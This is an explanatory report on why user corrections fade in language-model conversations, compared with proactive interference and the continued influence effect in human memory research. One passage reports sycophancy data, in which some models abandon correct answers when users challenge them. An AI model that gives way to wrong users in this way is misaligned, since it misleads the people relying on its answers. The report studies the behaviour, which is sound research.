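# Why corrections given in a conversation fade in language models: proactive interference and the continued influence effect compared

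## What it means for a correction to fade

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Users often correct them by changing a figure, dropping a formatting rule or taking back a claim. Sometimes the model follows the correction for a reply or two and then stops.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a monthly sales report with the amounts in dollars, and the assistant writes it. The user then says the amounts should be in euros, and the assistant rewrites the report. After four unrelated questions about train times and the wording of an email, the user asks for the next month's report, and the assistant gives the amounts in dollars again.

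One user complained on OpenAI's community forum that the assistant went back to earlier interpretations of a task after clear corrections (*Assistant ignores latest instructions and overrides user constraints in edits*). *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a conceptual paper on whether AI systems stay consistent over time, describes a similar failure, in which the model accepts a correction and later reintroduces an equally problematic option. These reports don't show how often this happens, but strong models also have trouble in controlled tests. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) spread single-message problems over as many as seven turns, in which a simulated user added details, revised them and switched tasks. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of school mathematics problems when each came in a single message and 80.5% when they were spread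 out. Revision was only one of the three kinds of change, so not all of that drop is due to corrections.

In this report, a correction is a user message that replaces, withdraws or denies something already in the conversation. It fades when it loses its effect in later turns.

### How a model reads a conversation

Within a chat, a model has no separate record of instructions from which it could delete an old one. It generates each reply from the context, which is all the text before that reply, including its own earlier answers. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, describes the input at each turn as the whole previous history plus the new message. Software usually stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, which saves computation but removes nothing from the context. The third turn still draws on all of the first two, according to lecture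 slides from UT Austin. "Forget that" therefore only adds another line of text, and the word "dollars" and the first report with its dollar signs remain in the context. Stale content is text that remains in the context after a later message has made it invalid. Asking a model to disregard it may achieve little. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of question answering about videos, an instruction to ignore earlier answers lowered one model's accuracy from 58.0% to 54.7% over 300 dialogues.

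Attention determines how much each earlier piece of text counts. For every token (a word or part of a word), the model holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it computes a third list, the query, compares it with every key, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of token *i* is exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*) over all tokens, where *s* is the score, and the values contribute to the prediction in proportion to these weights. If "euros" scored 2.0 and "dollars" 1.5, with nothing else in the context, the weights would be 0.62 and 0.38. An exponential is never zero, so stale content always keeps some weight, however small; *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes this as the absence of any mechanism for selective inhibition. The correction also can't change the key and value for "dollars", because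 in the usual chat model these depend only on the text up to that point. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction*, contrast this with a symbolic reasoning program, which takes a withdrawn premise off its list, whereas a language model has to suppress its use of words that are still there. Training can make models good at this, but they still have to do it again for every reply.

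### Five kinds of correction

Corrections differ in what they leave in force, and a model that copes with one kind may fail at another.

The simplest case is the **updated value**. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later, and 125 at discharge. The current value is 125. The older readings were right when the nurse took them, and they share a label with the current one.

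A **replaced rule** is one about how the model should answer, and a new rule takes its place, as in the move from dollars to euros. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests this in fifty-turn conversations, and in some of them the user swaps one rule for another every five or ten turns. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, treats an instruction as superseded once a later message of the same authority contradicts or overrides it.

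A **withdrawn rule** has no replacement, so the model only has to stop following it. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause*, describes a case in which a user tells a coding assistant to define an extra helper function, `audit_log`, in every program, and later drops the requirement. Several turns later, the assistant is still defining the function, occasionally right beside a comment saying it was removed.

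A **rejected proposal** was never in force. In an example from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user is buying four bags for a total of $300, suggests buying two instead, and then decides against it. The right answer remains $300, but the context now also contains the information needed to calculate $150. Chen and colleagues describe "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, in which a model treats anything mentioned in the conversation as a current requirement.

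The **retracted fact** is the most awkward case because other conclusions may rest on it. Park and colleagues use a small puzzle in which the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. The user then withdraws B's priority, but B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. Repeating the old answer therefore does not prove that the model ignored the retraction, so a tester needs cases in which the answer should change as well as cases in which it should stay the same.

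The same kind of correction can be worded in different ways. Chen and Huang, in *Exploring Conversational Adaptability*, distinguish implicit corrections, such as "In fact, park", from explicit ones, such as "Should have been park, not college". The explicit form is harder to misunderstand, but it also repeats the word "college" in the context.

### Persistence, relapse and depth

A correction can fade in two ways, and one number cannot capture both. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) starts from the net state of a conversation, which is the list of requirements in force after every addition, change and withdrawal. Persistence is the share of these requirements that a reply obeys. Relapse occurs when a reply enacts a rule, value or claim that the user has withdrawn or replaced, and the paper scores it as the share of those old rules that the reply satisfies.

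Suppose four rules currently apply to the sales report: amounts in euros, fewer than 100 words, a table, and a title in capitals. Two other rules, to use dollars and to end with a line thanking the sales team, have lapsed. The next report is 90 words long and has a table and a title in capitals, but it gives the amounts in dollars. It has no line thanking the sales team.

| Reply | Persistence | Relapse |
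|---|---|---|
| As described, in dollars | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| The same, but with no currency shown | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0/2 = 0 |
| In euros, all four rules obeyed, but thanking the sales team | 4/4 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The second reply has lost the correction without going back to the old behaviour. The third obeys everything in force and relapses anyway.

A reply that fits the old instruction is not always a relapse. If a user tightens a limit from 200 words to 100, a reply of 90 words satisfies both versions, and Varshney and Yadav do not count it. They also exclude any type of rule that the model satisfies more than 10% of the time without being asked. Zhu adds that a mention is not a relapse, so a program may include a comment about the removal of `audit_log` as long as it does not define `audit_log`. Dollar amounts may fail the 10% test, because a model might write them out of habit.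 To rule that out, a tester would have to run the same conversation without ever mentioning the first currency.

Depth is the number of turns since the correction. The reply that first switches to euros is at depth 0, and after four unrelated questions, the next report is at depth 5. Measuring at both depths separates corrections that worked and then faded from those that never worked. Suppose 100 users correct the model to use euros instead of dollars. In 20 conversations, the next reply still uses dollars. At depth 5, those 20 still use dollars, and 12 of the other 80 have gone back to them. A test at depth 5 alone would count all 32 as relapses, a rate of 32%. But the correction faded in only 12 of the 80 conversations where it had worked at first, or 15%. A clearer correction might have helped in the 20 conversations where the model never switched, but in the 12 where it switched back,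 the correction was already clear enough for the model to follow at depth 0.

Many published tests cannot distinguish a correction that faded from one that never took hold. Chen and colleagues score only the final reply. In Zhu's dialogues the model writes only one program, at the end, so no single dialogue could show a withdrawal first working and then failing. Zhu could still compare dialogues of different lengths, and found relapse in about 23% of cases at the turn of withdrawal, with no detectable rise afterwards. That looks much more like a correction that never took hold. Canaverde and colleagues score every reply, and find that average accuracy returns to its starting level when a new rule arrives and then falls again. The average can fall that way only if the model followed the rule at first in some conversations and broke it later, which is fading.

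### Failures that look the same

The model could also return to dollars because it can no longer see the correction. Every model has a context limit, which Anthropic lists as up to a million tokens for its larger Claude models. A short exchange about a sales report comes nowhere near such a limit, but a long conversation can exceed it, and applications then cut or summarise the history. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT conversations may be truncated without the user knowing. Cutting the oldest messages first would not favour the old instruction, because the request for dollars would be removed before the request for euros. A summary is riskier because it could keep the original request and leave out the change.

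Long texts cause a second problem well before the limit. Anthropic's documentation uses the term "context rot" for the decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. Part of this is a search problem, like finding one sentence in a long book. Wang and Sun separate search from interference, the difficulty of picking the right item when similar but wrong ones surround it. They always asked for the latest value under a given label, so the target was easy to specify. In one experiment, they kept the input length constant and varied the number of competing values. Accuracy still fell as that number grew, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same item. The sales dialogue alone is not enough to separate the two causes, because every unrelated question adds both depth and length.

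Fading differs from sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a user who is wrong. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* (2026), users questioned correct answers. DeepSeek's model kept between 57% and 69% of them, depending on the phrasing of the challenge, while OpenAI's kept over 99%. In fading, the user is right or is entitled to decide, and the model drifts back to its earlier answer. If the user was wrong, going back is an improvement, so a fair test of fading has to use corrections that should last. Both failures can occur in one system. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies personal agents that save notes between sessions, including claims they should not have accepted. Retracting such a claim in conversation helped less than correcting the notes, because the agent could pick it up again from the notes.

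### Why consult psychology

People have trouble with corrections too, and psychologists have studied this in controlled experiments for decades. Two of their findings resemble the model's return to dollars. In proactive interference, older learning makes it harder to recall newer learning tied to the same cue. In the continued influence effect, people keep reasoning from a claim after it has been retracted, often even though they remember the retraction. Proactive interference suggests that the model has trouble selecting "euros" over "dollars", while the continued influence effect suggests that it could state the change correctly and still write a report in dollars.

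An analogy with people is useful as long as it makes predictions that can fail. It can predict which errors to expect and what makes them more frequent, and it can suggest remedies. Wang and Sun borrowed their test from the psychology of proactive interference for this reason, and the models made the expected errors but differed from people in other ways. In people, the interference levels off as old items accumulate, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling towards zero. Instructions to set old material aside help people but barely helped the models. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared how much older material interferes with newer material and how much newer material interferes with older. In all 39 models, the older material interfered more, which is the reverse of the usual human result with learned word pairs.

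Even very similar errors in people and models would not show a shared mechanism. A person who misremembers a phone number has no transcript to look at, whereas a model fails even with the exact text in its context. Wang and Sun describe their result as a "working memory bottleneck", which fairly describes a limit on performance but does not identify any part of the model that works like human working memory. Finding the mechanism requires experiments on the model's internals. Park and colleagues tried one, blocking the model's attention to the original evidence or to its own first answer, and the effects varied by task.

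## Proactive interference in human memory

In proactive interference, older learning makes newer material harder to recall. For example, someone who has known a friend by her maiden name for years may have trouble recalling her married name. The friend is the cue that both names share. In retroactive interference, the effect is reversed, and learning the married name makes the maiden name harder to recall. Both examples come from the encyclopedia entry *Interference and Forgetting*.

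The earliest experiments on interference used a task much like following a new rule that replaces an old one. *Interference theory*, MacLeod's history of the field, describes how John Bergström in 1893 timed people sorting 80 cards into piles according to the word or picture on each card. Bergström then rearranged the piles and had them sort the shuffled deck again. They took considerably longer the second time and often went back to the old positions. When the second deck had different words or pictures, they lost almost no time, so tiredness was not the cause.

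### The paired-list design

Most later experiments used pairs of words. *Buildup and release from proactive interference* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) gives an example in which a learner studies *house–rent* in a first list and *house–lease* in a second. This is an A–B, A–C design, where A is the cue, B the old response and C the new one. To test for proactive interference, the experimenter shows "house", and the learner has to answer "lease".

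People forget some words even without interference, so the second list also includes pairs with a new cue, such as *table–cook*, as a baseline. Proactive interference is the gap between recall of these pairs and recall of the pairs with a reused cue. Suppose the second list has 20 pairs of each type, and a learner recalls 15 words with new cues but only 10 with reused ones. Interference has then lowered recall by 25 percentage points. If six of the ten misses on reused cues are old words, such as "rent" for "lease", those six are intrusions. The other four may be blanks, which interference can also cause, because a learner may think of "rent", realise that it is wrong and still not find "lease". To measure retroactive interference, the experimenter asks for first-list words such as "rent" instead, and compares the score with recall of first-list words whose cues were not reused in the second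 list.

The design has two intervals with roughly opposite effects. The first is the gap between the old list and the new one. Rescorla, writing about spontaneous recovery, cites evidence that the first list harms later recall of the second more when this gap is shorter. One exception is Ray's 1945 finding, reported by MacLeod, that interference rose before it fell as the gap grew to two weeks. The second interval is the delay between learning the new list and taking the test, and a longer delay usually makes proactive interference worse. In the sales report example, the first interval corresponds to the turns between "dollars" and "euros", and the second to depth.

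### How much old lists matter

Until the 1950s, most psychologists blamed forgetting on what a person had learned afterwards. If someone learned a list in the laboratory and had forgotten part of it a week later, they attributed the loss to other things the person had learned that week. In 1957 Benton Underwood, a psychologist at Northwestern University, set out to challenge this view. He gathered all the studies he could find in which people learned a final list and were tested on it 24 hours later, and in which the number of earlier lists was known. According to MacLeod, the more lists people had learned before the final one, the more of the final list they forgot.

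The effect was large. Keppel (2001), a former assistant of Underwood's, reports in the memoir *Benton J. Underwood* that people who had learned only one list forgot 20–25% of it, whereas studies with several lists usually reported about 75% forgetting. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first forgetting curve in 1885, had memorised a great many lists, so the steepness of his curve was partly due to his own earlier learning.

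Separate studies may differ in more than the number of lists, but Greenberg and Underwood had found the same trend within a single experiment in 1950, and a very different kind of test soon supported it. In 1959 Lloyd and Margaret Peterson read out three consonants and then had people count backwards to keep them from rehearsing. Recall fell from almost perfect after 3 seconds to below 10% after 18. The Petersons averaged over many trials for each person, so earlier trials could have interfered with later ones, and the memories may not have simply faded with time.

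Keppel and Underwood (1962) looked at the first three trials separately. In one experiment, recall levelled off at 99% on the first trial and at 58% by the third. People had to remember the letters over the same kind of delay each time, so time and counting alone could not explain the drop. MacLeod quotes their conclusion that there was "a severe proactive effect produced by a single prior item". However, the items shared only a general type and a task, not a specific cue word.

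### Competition for the same cue

The oldest explanation is response competition, which John McGeoch developed in the 1930s and 1940s. The word "house" brings both "rent" and "lease" to mind, and the wrong one can block the right one. Kliegl and Bäuml cite evidence that extra practice with the old pairs lowers recall of the new words, while extra practice with the new pairs raises it, as one would expect if the old and new words were competing.

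In a simple formula for proactive interference, the chance of retrieving the newest response to a cue is its strength divided by the total strength of all responses to that cue. If the newest response, "lease", has a strength of 3 and the old one, "rent", has a strength of 1, the chance of retrieving "lease" is 3/4. With three old words of strength 1 it falls to 3/6, and with nine it falls to 3/12. Watkins and Watkins (1975) called the general principle cue overload: the more responses a cue has, and the stronger the competitors are, the less likely it is to produce the right one. The number of competing items is the interference load. A language model's attention weights are also shares of a total, which is a reason to look for a load effect in models but not evidence that one exists.

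Proactive interference grows with delay, which competition alone does not explain. One possibility, proposed by Underwood in 1945, is that people remember both words but lose track of which came last. Suppose someone learned the first list 60 minutes ago and the second 10 minutes ago. The first is six times as old, so the two are easy to tell apart. After another 24 hours, their ages are 25 hours and 24 hours 10 minutes, a difference of about 3%. Kliegl and Bäuml give the example of a politician who has changed position on taxes. A voter may remember both statements but not know which is current.

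Several results fit this account. Proactive interference often appears only when the test is delayed. It is also weaker when people spread their practice on the old list over four days instead of doing it all in one, which presumably makes the two lists easier to place in time. People who have studied earlier lists also take longer on average to produce the words they recall, which suggests they are searching a larger set. The explanation applies less easily to language models, because the order of the messages is part of the text the model reads.

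Proactive interference may arise partly during study. As people study one list after another, their pupils, a rough index of attention, get smaller, which suggests that their attention flags. Kliegl and Bäuml conclude that both learning and recall contribute to the interference. They also note that when the category of words changed, recall improved but the pupils did not widen again, so restored attention cannot fully explain the improvement.

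### Why the old answer comes back

The explanation that best fits a fading correction is that the old response weakens while people learn the new one and later recovers. This idea came from research on retroactive interference. In 1940 Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin had people learn one list, practise a second, and then relearn the first. More practice on the second list interfered more with the first, but people made fewer intrusions from the second list when they had practised it a lot. If competition between the two lists were the only cause, intrusions should have risen with the interference. Melton and Irwin concluded that people were also unlearning the old responses, which had become errors during practice on the second list.

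A direct test had to distinguish between an old response that had weakened and one that people still remembered but didn't give because the new response was stronger. In 1954 Briggs showed people the cue and asked for the first response that came to mind. They gave old responses less often as they practised the new ones, but the test couldn't show whether they could still have given the old word if asked. Barnes and Underwood (1959) therefore asked for both responses to each cue. As people practised the second list, they recalled more of the new words and fewer of the old ones, even though they no longer had to choose. MacLeod reports that Barnes and Underwood compared this with extinction, in which an animal gradually stops making a response that no longer earns a reward, though it has not forgotten the response.

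Extinguished responses tend to return after a rest (spontaneous recovery). If old words do the same, proactive interference should grow with delay. Underwood had found signs of this in 1948, when he had people learn two lists with the same cues in quick succession. After five hours, they recalled more of the second list than the first. By two days after learning, they had forgotten more of the second list but no more of the first, and they recalled the two equally well. Interference from the old words could therefore grow without those words becoming stronger, because the new ones had weakened.

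The same formula can illustrate the change, with invented strengths. Just after the second list, "lease" might have a strength of 3 and the weakened "rent" only 0.5, so the chance of retrieving "lease" is 3/3.5, or 86%. Two days later, if "rent" has recovered to 2 without further practice and "lease" has dropped to 2, the chance is 50%.

In the encyclopedia entry *Forgetting*, Underwood derives the further prediction that practising the new list in sessions separated by long breaks should weaken the old responses more permanently, because they can recover during each break and be extinguished again in the next session. Spaced practice did reduce proactive interference, and the reduction was very large with breaks of about 24 hours. However, this does not prove that unlearning took place, because the same result would be expected if spacing made the new list stronger or easier to place in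 time.

The theory also made a prediction that clearly failed. Underwood reasoned that even a person who learns only one list has a lifetime of earlier word associations, which should recover and interfere. People should therefore forget more of a list that clashes with strong language habits than of one that does not. In many studies, people forgot about 15–20% of a well-learned list in a day, and the type of list made little or no difference.

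Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, offer a different explanation for changes over time. In their model, people store each item with some of its surrounding context, such as place, mood and passing thoughts, and retrieve it more easily when the context at the test overlaps with the stored one. Immediately after the second list, the present context strongly favours the new words. As the context drifts, the new words lose that advantage and the old words become relatively easier to retrieve. This can happen without the old words ever having been unlearned.

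Elapsed time alone cannot produce this recovery in a chat model, because the model reads the same text whether the user waits a minute or a week before the next message. Any equivalent would have to come from the turns added after the correction, which change the context and move the correction further from its end.

### Which kind is stronger in people

Psychologists often treat retroactive interference as stronger than proactive interference, and this is a good description of tests taken soon after the second list. Slamecka and Neath, in another entry called *Forgetting*, explain that the first list is then at its weakest and the second at its strongest, so retroactive interference should be much larger. MacLeod reports that Melton and von Lackum found more retroactive than proactive interference with ordered lists in 1941, and that McGeoch and Underwood found a weaker version of this pattern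 with word pairs in 1943.

According to Underwood, this advantage is gone after 24 hours, when the two kinds of interference cause about the same amount of forgetting. Proactive interference also depends on how much a person learned earlier. Kliegl and Bäuml cite studies in which more practice on the first list increased it, though one study disagreed, and Underwood's 1957 analysis showed that it increased with the number of earlier lists. Someone who has learned a dozen earlier lists and takes the test the next day is therefore likely to show much more proactive interference than someone who has just learned two lists for the first time.

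Studies also disagree about how interference varies with the material and the type of test. Ausubel, Robbins and Blake suggested in 1957 that proactive interference was the greater problem when people learn from text, while Slamecka found in 1960 that the usual retroactive effects extended to text. Heine found in 1914 that retroactive interference was robust when people had to recall the material and absent when they only had to recognise it, but in 1947 Peixotto found it in recognition too.

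A claim that people and language models differ in which kind of interference is stronger therefore needs to include the delay before people were tested. In the 39 models mentioned earlier, older material always did more harm than newer material. People show the reverse in an immediate test, but the contrast is much smaller a day later, when both kinds of interference are about equally strong in people.

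### What reduces interference

The best-known way to reduce proactive interference is to change the category of the items. In the standard experiment, people try to remember three fruits on each of three trials, and their recall gets worse from one trial to the next. On the fourth trial, some people get three more fruits and others get items from a new category, such as three animals. Recall is much better for the animals. Wickens, Born and Allen (1963) called this release from proactive interference, and Wickens (1970) used it to compare different kinds of change. A new category of meaning gave considerable release, whereas a change in word length typically gave none. Larger changes in category also give more release. Kliegl and Bäuml report more after a switch from fruits to professions than after a switch from fruits to vegetables.

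Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972) showed that part of this relief arises at recall. According to MacLeod, they gave people the names of outdoor games on three trials and indoor games on the fourth. Recall improved only for people who were told of the difference, including those told after studying the last set. Being told that late could not have changed how they studied the words, so it must have helped them search for the right ones.

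Telling people to forget the old material can also reduce proactive interference. In 1965, Muther gave people 20 items and told them to forget 10. They remembered the other 10 considerably better than people who had to remember all 20, but not as well as people who had seen only 10. In the two-list version, experimenters tell some learners to forget the first list before they study the second, and tell others to keep remembering it. Those told to forget recall the second list better. Geiselman, Bjork and Fishman (1983) note that the instruction can remove the interference, "sometimes completely", and Kliegl and Bäuml report that recall often matches that of people who never had a first list. However, learners told to forget the first list recall it worse if the experimenter later asks for it.

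Psychologists disagree about how the instruction to forget works. People may suppress the link between the old words and the situation in which they learned them, a process sometimes called unbinding. They may also shift to a different state of mind. Sahakyan and Kelley (2002) found a similar effect when people imagined their childhood home or being invisible between the two lists, which improved their recall of the second. A third explanation is that people study the new list in a better way. In support of this, Sahakyan and Delaney (2003) found that the instruction did not reduce interference at all when people had to use the same study method for both lists. The benefit may therefore depend on what people do with the new material, which would help to explain why similar instructions barely helped the models that Wang and Sun tested.

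Remembering the old answer can also help, provided that people remember it as old. Kliegl and Bäuml describe experiments in which learners had to point out second-list pairs whose response had changed and name the earlier word. When learners noticed the change and still remembered it at the test, they recalled the new word better than words paired with new cues. When they had noticed the change but no longer remembered it, they showed the usual interference. One explanation is that noticing a change joins the two words and their order into a single memory. Because the comparison sorts the pairs by what people remembered afterwards, some of the advantage may come from pairs that were easier to remember anyway. Studies of corrected fake news have found similar benefits.

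Testing people on the old list before they study the new one also helps and reduces intrusions. In a typical experiment, people study five lists, and some recall each of the first four before moving on. This group remembers the fifth list better than people who spend the same time rereading the earlier lists or doing arithmetic.

Resisting interference also seems to take attention. People with a high working memory capacity, who can hold and use more information at once, usually experience less proactive interference. When Kane and Engle (2000) gave such people a second task to do while they studied, their interference increased. People with low capacity already had pronounced interference, and it stayed about the same when they did the second task.

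### How to recognise it

The most direct sign of proactive interference is an intrusion, an error in which old material appears in place of new. If a model is told to use dollars, then corrected to euros, and still writes dollars, the old instruction may have intruded, but competition with an earlier instruction would not explain an answer in yen, which nobody has mentioned. Intrusions can come from much earlier material. MacLeod cites a 1948 study by Bugelski in which words from the first list still turned up when people were trying to recall the tenth. But Melton and Irwin's result is a reason not to count only intrusions, because old material can also leave a person with no answer at all.

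Errors should also rise with interference load. A model should make more errors when the user has switched from dollars to pounds to yen to euros than when the user has changed currency once, even if the two conversations are equally long. The old items have to be similar enough to the current one to compete with it, so three earlier currencies should cause more currency errors than three earlier changes to the title.

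Testing whether performance recovers after a change of category is stricter, because a model that only gets worse as the conversation grows should not recover. After several changes of currency, the tester could give either another currency rule or a first rule about something else, such as column order, at the same point in the conversation, and compare how well the model follows each. If interference is responsible, the model should follow the column rule better. The tester would first have to check that the two rules are equally easy to follow when each is given alone.

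## The continued influence effect in human reasoning

In *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (2022), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues define the continued influence effect as the lasting influence of false information on people's thinking after they have received a correction and accepted it as true. People can usually recall the correction, but the false information still affects the conclusions they draw. This differs from proactive interference, in which a learner who answers "rent" instead of "lease" has failed to recall the newer word.

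### The warehouse fire

Much of the research is based on a story from a 1988 experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert adapted it, and their 1994 paper became the standard reference. They had already reported the main result in a shorter paper, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992).

The story consists of thirteen short messages, one to a page, about a fire at a stationery warehouse. The fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire. A police investigator called Lucas then reports that the closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Further messages describe thick, oily smoke, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. Lucas later reports that the closet had actually been empty. No message says that the paint was to blame for the fire, so readers make that connection themselves.

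In the 1992 experiment, 64 students read the messages at their own pace and could not turn back. Some read the correction immediately after the claim about the paint, and others read it near the end of the story. A control group never read the claim, because their version described the closet as empty from the start. All the students wrote down what they remembered and then spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. They then answered ten questions about facts in the story, ten that required inference, and two about whether they had noticed a correction. The inference questions included what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay.

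A scorer who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers. The table gives the average number per student.

| Type of answer | Late correction | Immediate correction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits carelessly stored paint and gas | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Fits another reasonable cause, such as the stationery | 3.3 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Mentions paint or gas as if it had been there | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

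All the students who read the late correction could recall it, as could 90.9% of those who read the immediate one. Johnson and Seifert found the same pattern when they left out the students who could not recall the correction. The three groups remembered the rest of the story equally well.

Students who read the correction straight away relied on the paint as much as the others did. They had almost no time to draw conclusions from the paint before it was corrected, and they had not yet read about the smoke, the explosions or the fumes. Their reliance on it is therefore unlikely to come only from earlier conclusions that the correction left in place. Johnson and Seifert concluded that people can go back to a withdrawn claim after the correction, when they need it to explain something.

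### How large the effect is

Later work has found a smaller effect. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) gave a French translation of the story to 44 people online. For each of six inference questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers involving the paint, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half of the 1.52 in Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiment. With so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

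An earlier replication had a more ambiguous result. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (2019), Connor Desai and Reimers included a control group that read the correction without the original claim. This group mentioned paint and gas as often as people who had read the claim. The correction described the closet as "reportedly containing" paint and gas, and Connor Desai and Reimers thought that naming the materials had been enough to influence both groups. Laurent and colleagues object that the correction may instead have worked, since people sometimes suggest paint or gas without having read about either.

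The continued influence effect is very small on average. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely eliminate the effect of false claims (*r* = –0.05, *p* = 0.045). This correlation is equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation and is barely statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

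Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when a credible source had made the false claim, when people had encountered it several times, or when some time had passed before the correction. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from whoever had made the claim. In a chat with a language model, the user who withdraws a claim is usually the one who made it, which is one of the conditions that make corrections more effective in people.

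Corrections can substantially reduce belief in a false claim even when they don't eliminate it. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a meta-analysis of 65 studies, reports that corrections had a moderate effect on belief (*r* = 0.35). The effect was much larger for claims that researchers had made up (0.48) than for misinformation that circulated in the real world (0.14). Psychologists still disagree about how well corrections work on scientific topics. In a 2025 critique of an earlier meta-analysis, Butler and colleagues argued that corrections of false claims about science are effective. Chan and Albarracin, who wrote the meta-analysis, responded in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

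### Failing to retrieve the correction

One explanation is that people store both the claim and the correction, but only the claim comes to mind when they need an answer. A question about explosions strongly cues the gas cylinders but only weakly cues Lucas's second message. The same person could therefore rely on the gas cylinders to explain the explosions, yet recall the correction when asked whether the story contained one, because that question strongly cues the message.

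In one version of this account, people remember the claim with a tag that marks it as false. Retrieving the tag always brings back the claim, but people can retrieve the claim without the tag. The claim comes to mind automatically because it is familiar, but recalling the tag takes effort. Ecker and colleagues cite evidence that the effect is stronger when people have encountered the claim more often, are older, or are tested later. Each of these should make the claim more familiar or the correction harder to recollect.

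Brain imaging gives some further support. Continued reliance on a corrected claim is associated with brain activity while people answer the inference questions, not while they read the correction. However, the scans also suggest that people recollect the claim rather than merely find it familiar, which does not fit the version of the explanation in which retrieval is automatic. Ecker and colleagues regard this evidence as preliminary.

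Similar competition occurs in ordinary reading. *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?* gives the example of a character who decides to buy an oboe, then changes her mind and buys a cello. Both instruments may stay in the reader's memory, and the more active one is more likely to affect how the reader understands what follows. This resembles the response competition that psychologists use to explain proactive interference, so proactive interference and the continued influence effect may share part of their mechanism.

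### A gap in the story

The main alternative explanation is based on the mental model, a person's picture of what happened and why. In the warehouse story, the paint and gas explain the oily smoke, the explosions and the fumes. Without the paint and gas, these events have no obvious cause. Because an incomplete explanation is unsatisfying, people may keep the paint in their mental model or fail to work the correction into it.

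If this is right, the paint should matter only when it helps to explain the fire. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested this with 61 students. Some read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas. They gave an average of 1.13 answers that fitted paint and gas as a cause, although 80% of them could recall what the shop sold. Students who read that the materials were in the closet, and later that the closet was empty, averaged 3.40. Those who never read a correction averaged 3.88, which was not significantly more. Remembering the paint was therefore not enough to produce the effect.

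A second experiment, with 81 students, gave some of them another explanation for the fire. After learning that the closet was empty, they read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums, which pointed to arson.

| What students read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint, never corrected | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
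| Paint, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, no paint | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The plain correction made almost no difference, while the arson evidence brought the answers close to those of students who had never read about the paint, although students still mentioned it. Only 75% of those who read about arson could recall the correction, compared with 95% of those who read the plain correction. The groups were small, but memory for the correction alone cannot easily explain this result, because the group that recalled it less often was also less influenced by the paint.

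The effect is also less consistent when a false claim does not explain anything. According to *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), some studies find that an allegation still affects people's impressions of someone after it is withdrawn, and others do not. This may be because these studies often describe a person through a series of unrelated acts, so the allegation is not part of a larger story.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) is the most direct test of the mental-model account. In the study, 435 people read a news report about dead fish in a river. One source accused a drug company of dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence for this. Each source was either a journalist with a good record or a blogger with a bad one. About half of the readers learned about a source's record before reading its statement. The others learned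 about it only after reading the statement and answering questions about how they understood the situation. After 45 minutes of other tasks, everyone rated statements such as one that the company should take responsibility.

The sources' records affected only the readers who knew them before reading. Among these readers, a trustworthy accuser increased reliance on the accusation, and a trustworthy source for the retraction reduced it. This is what we would expect if people rely on a mental model they build while reading. If they instead formed their judgement at the final test from whatever they could retrieve, the records should have affected both groups, because all the readers had learned them well before that test.

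The experiment does not completely rule out retrieval failure. Hey and colleagues acknowledge that readers who learned the records late may not have retrieved them at the test, though they think this unlikely. Everyone read both the accusation and its retraction, so the results show what strengthens or weakens reliance on the accusation, but not how much these readers relied on it compared with people who never read it. Among readers who knew the records in advance, understanding before the retraction predicted final judgement about as well as understanding after it. Hey and colleagues infer that the retraction created a new version of the mental model while the old one remained accessible. If so, the two versions could still compete, and the two explanations are compatible.

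### Reasons to doubt the correction

Both explanations treat continued reliance on corrected misinformation as a mistake. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020) argue in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that it can be reasonable. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* explains that whether it is reasonable depends on how reliable the sources of the original claim and the correction are, and whether they are independent of each other.

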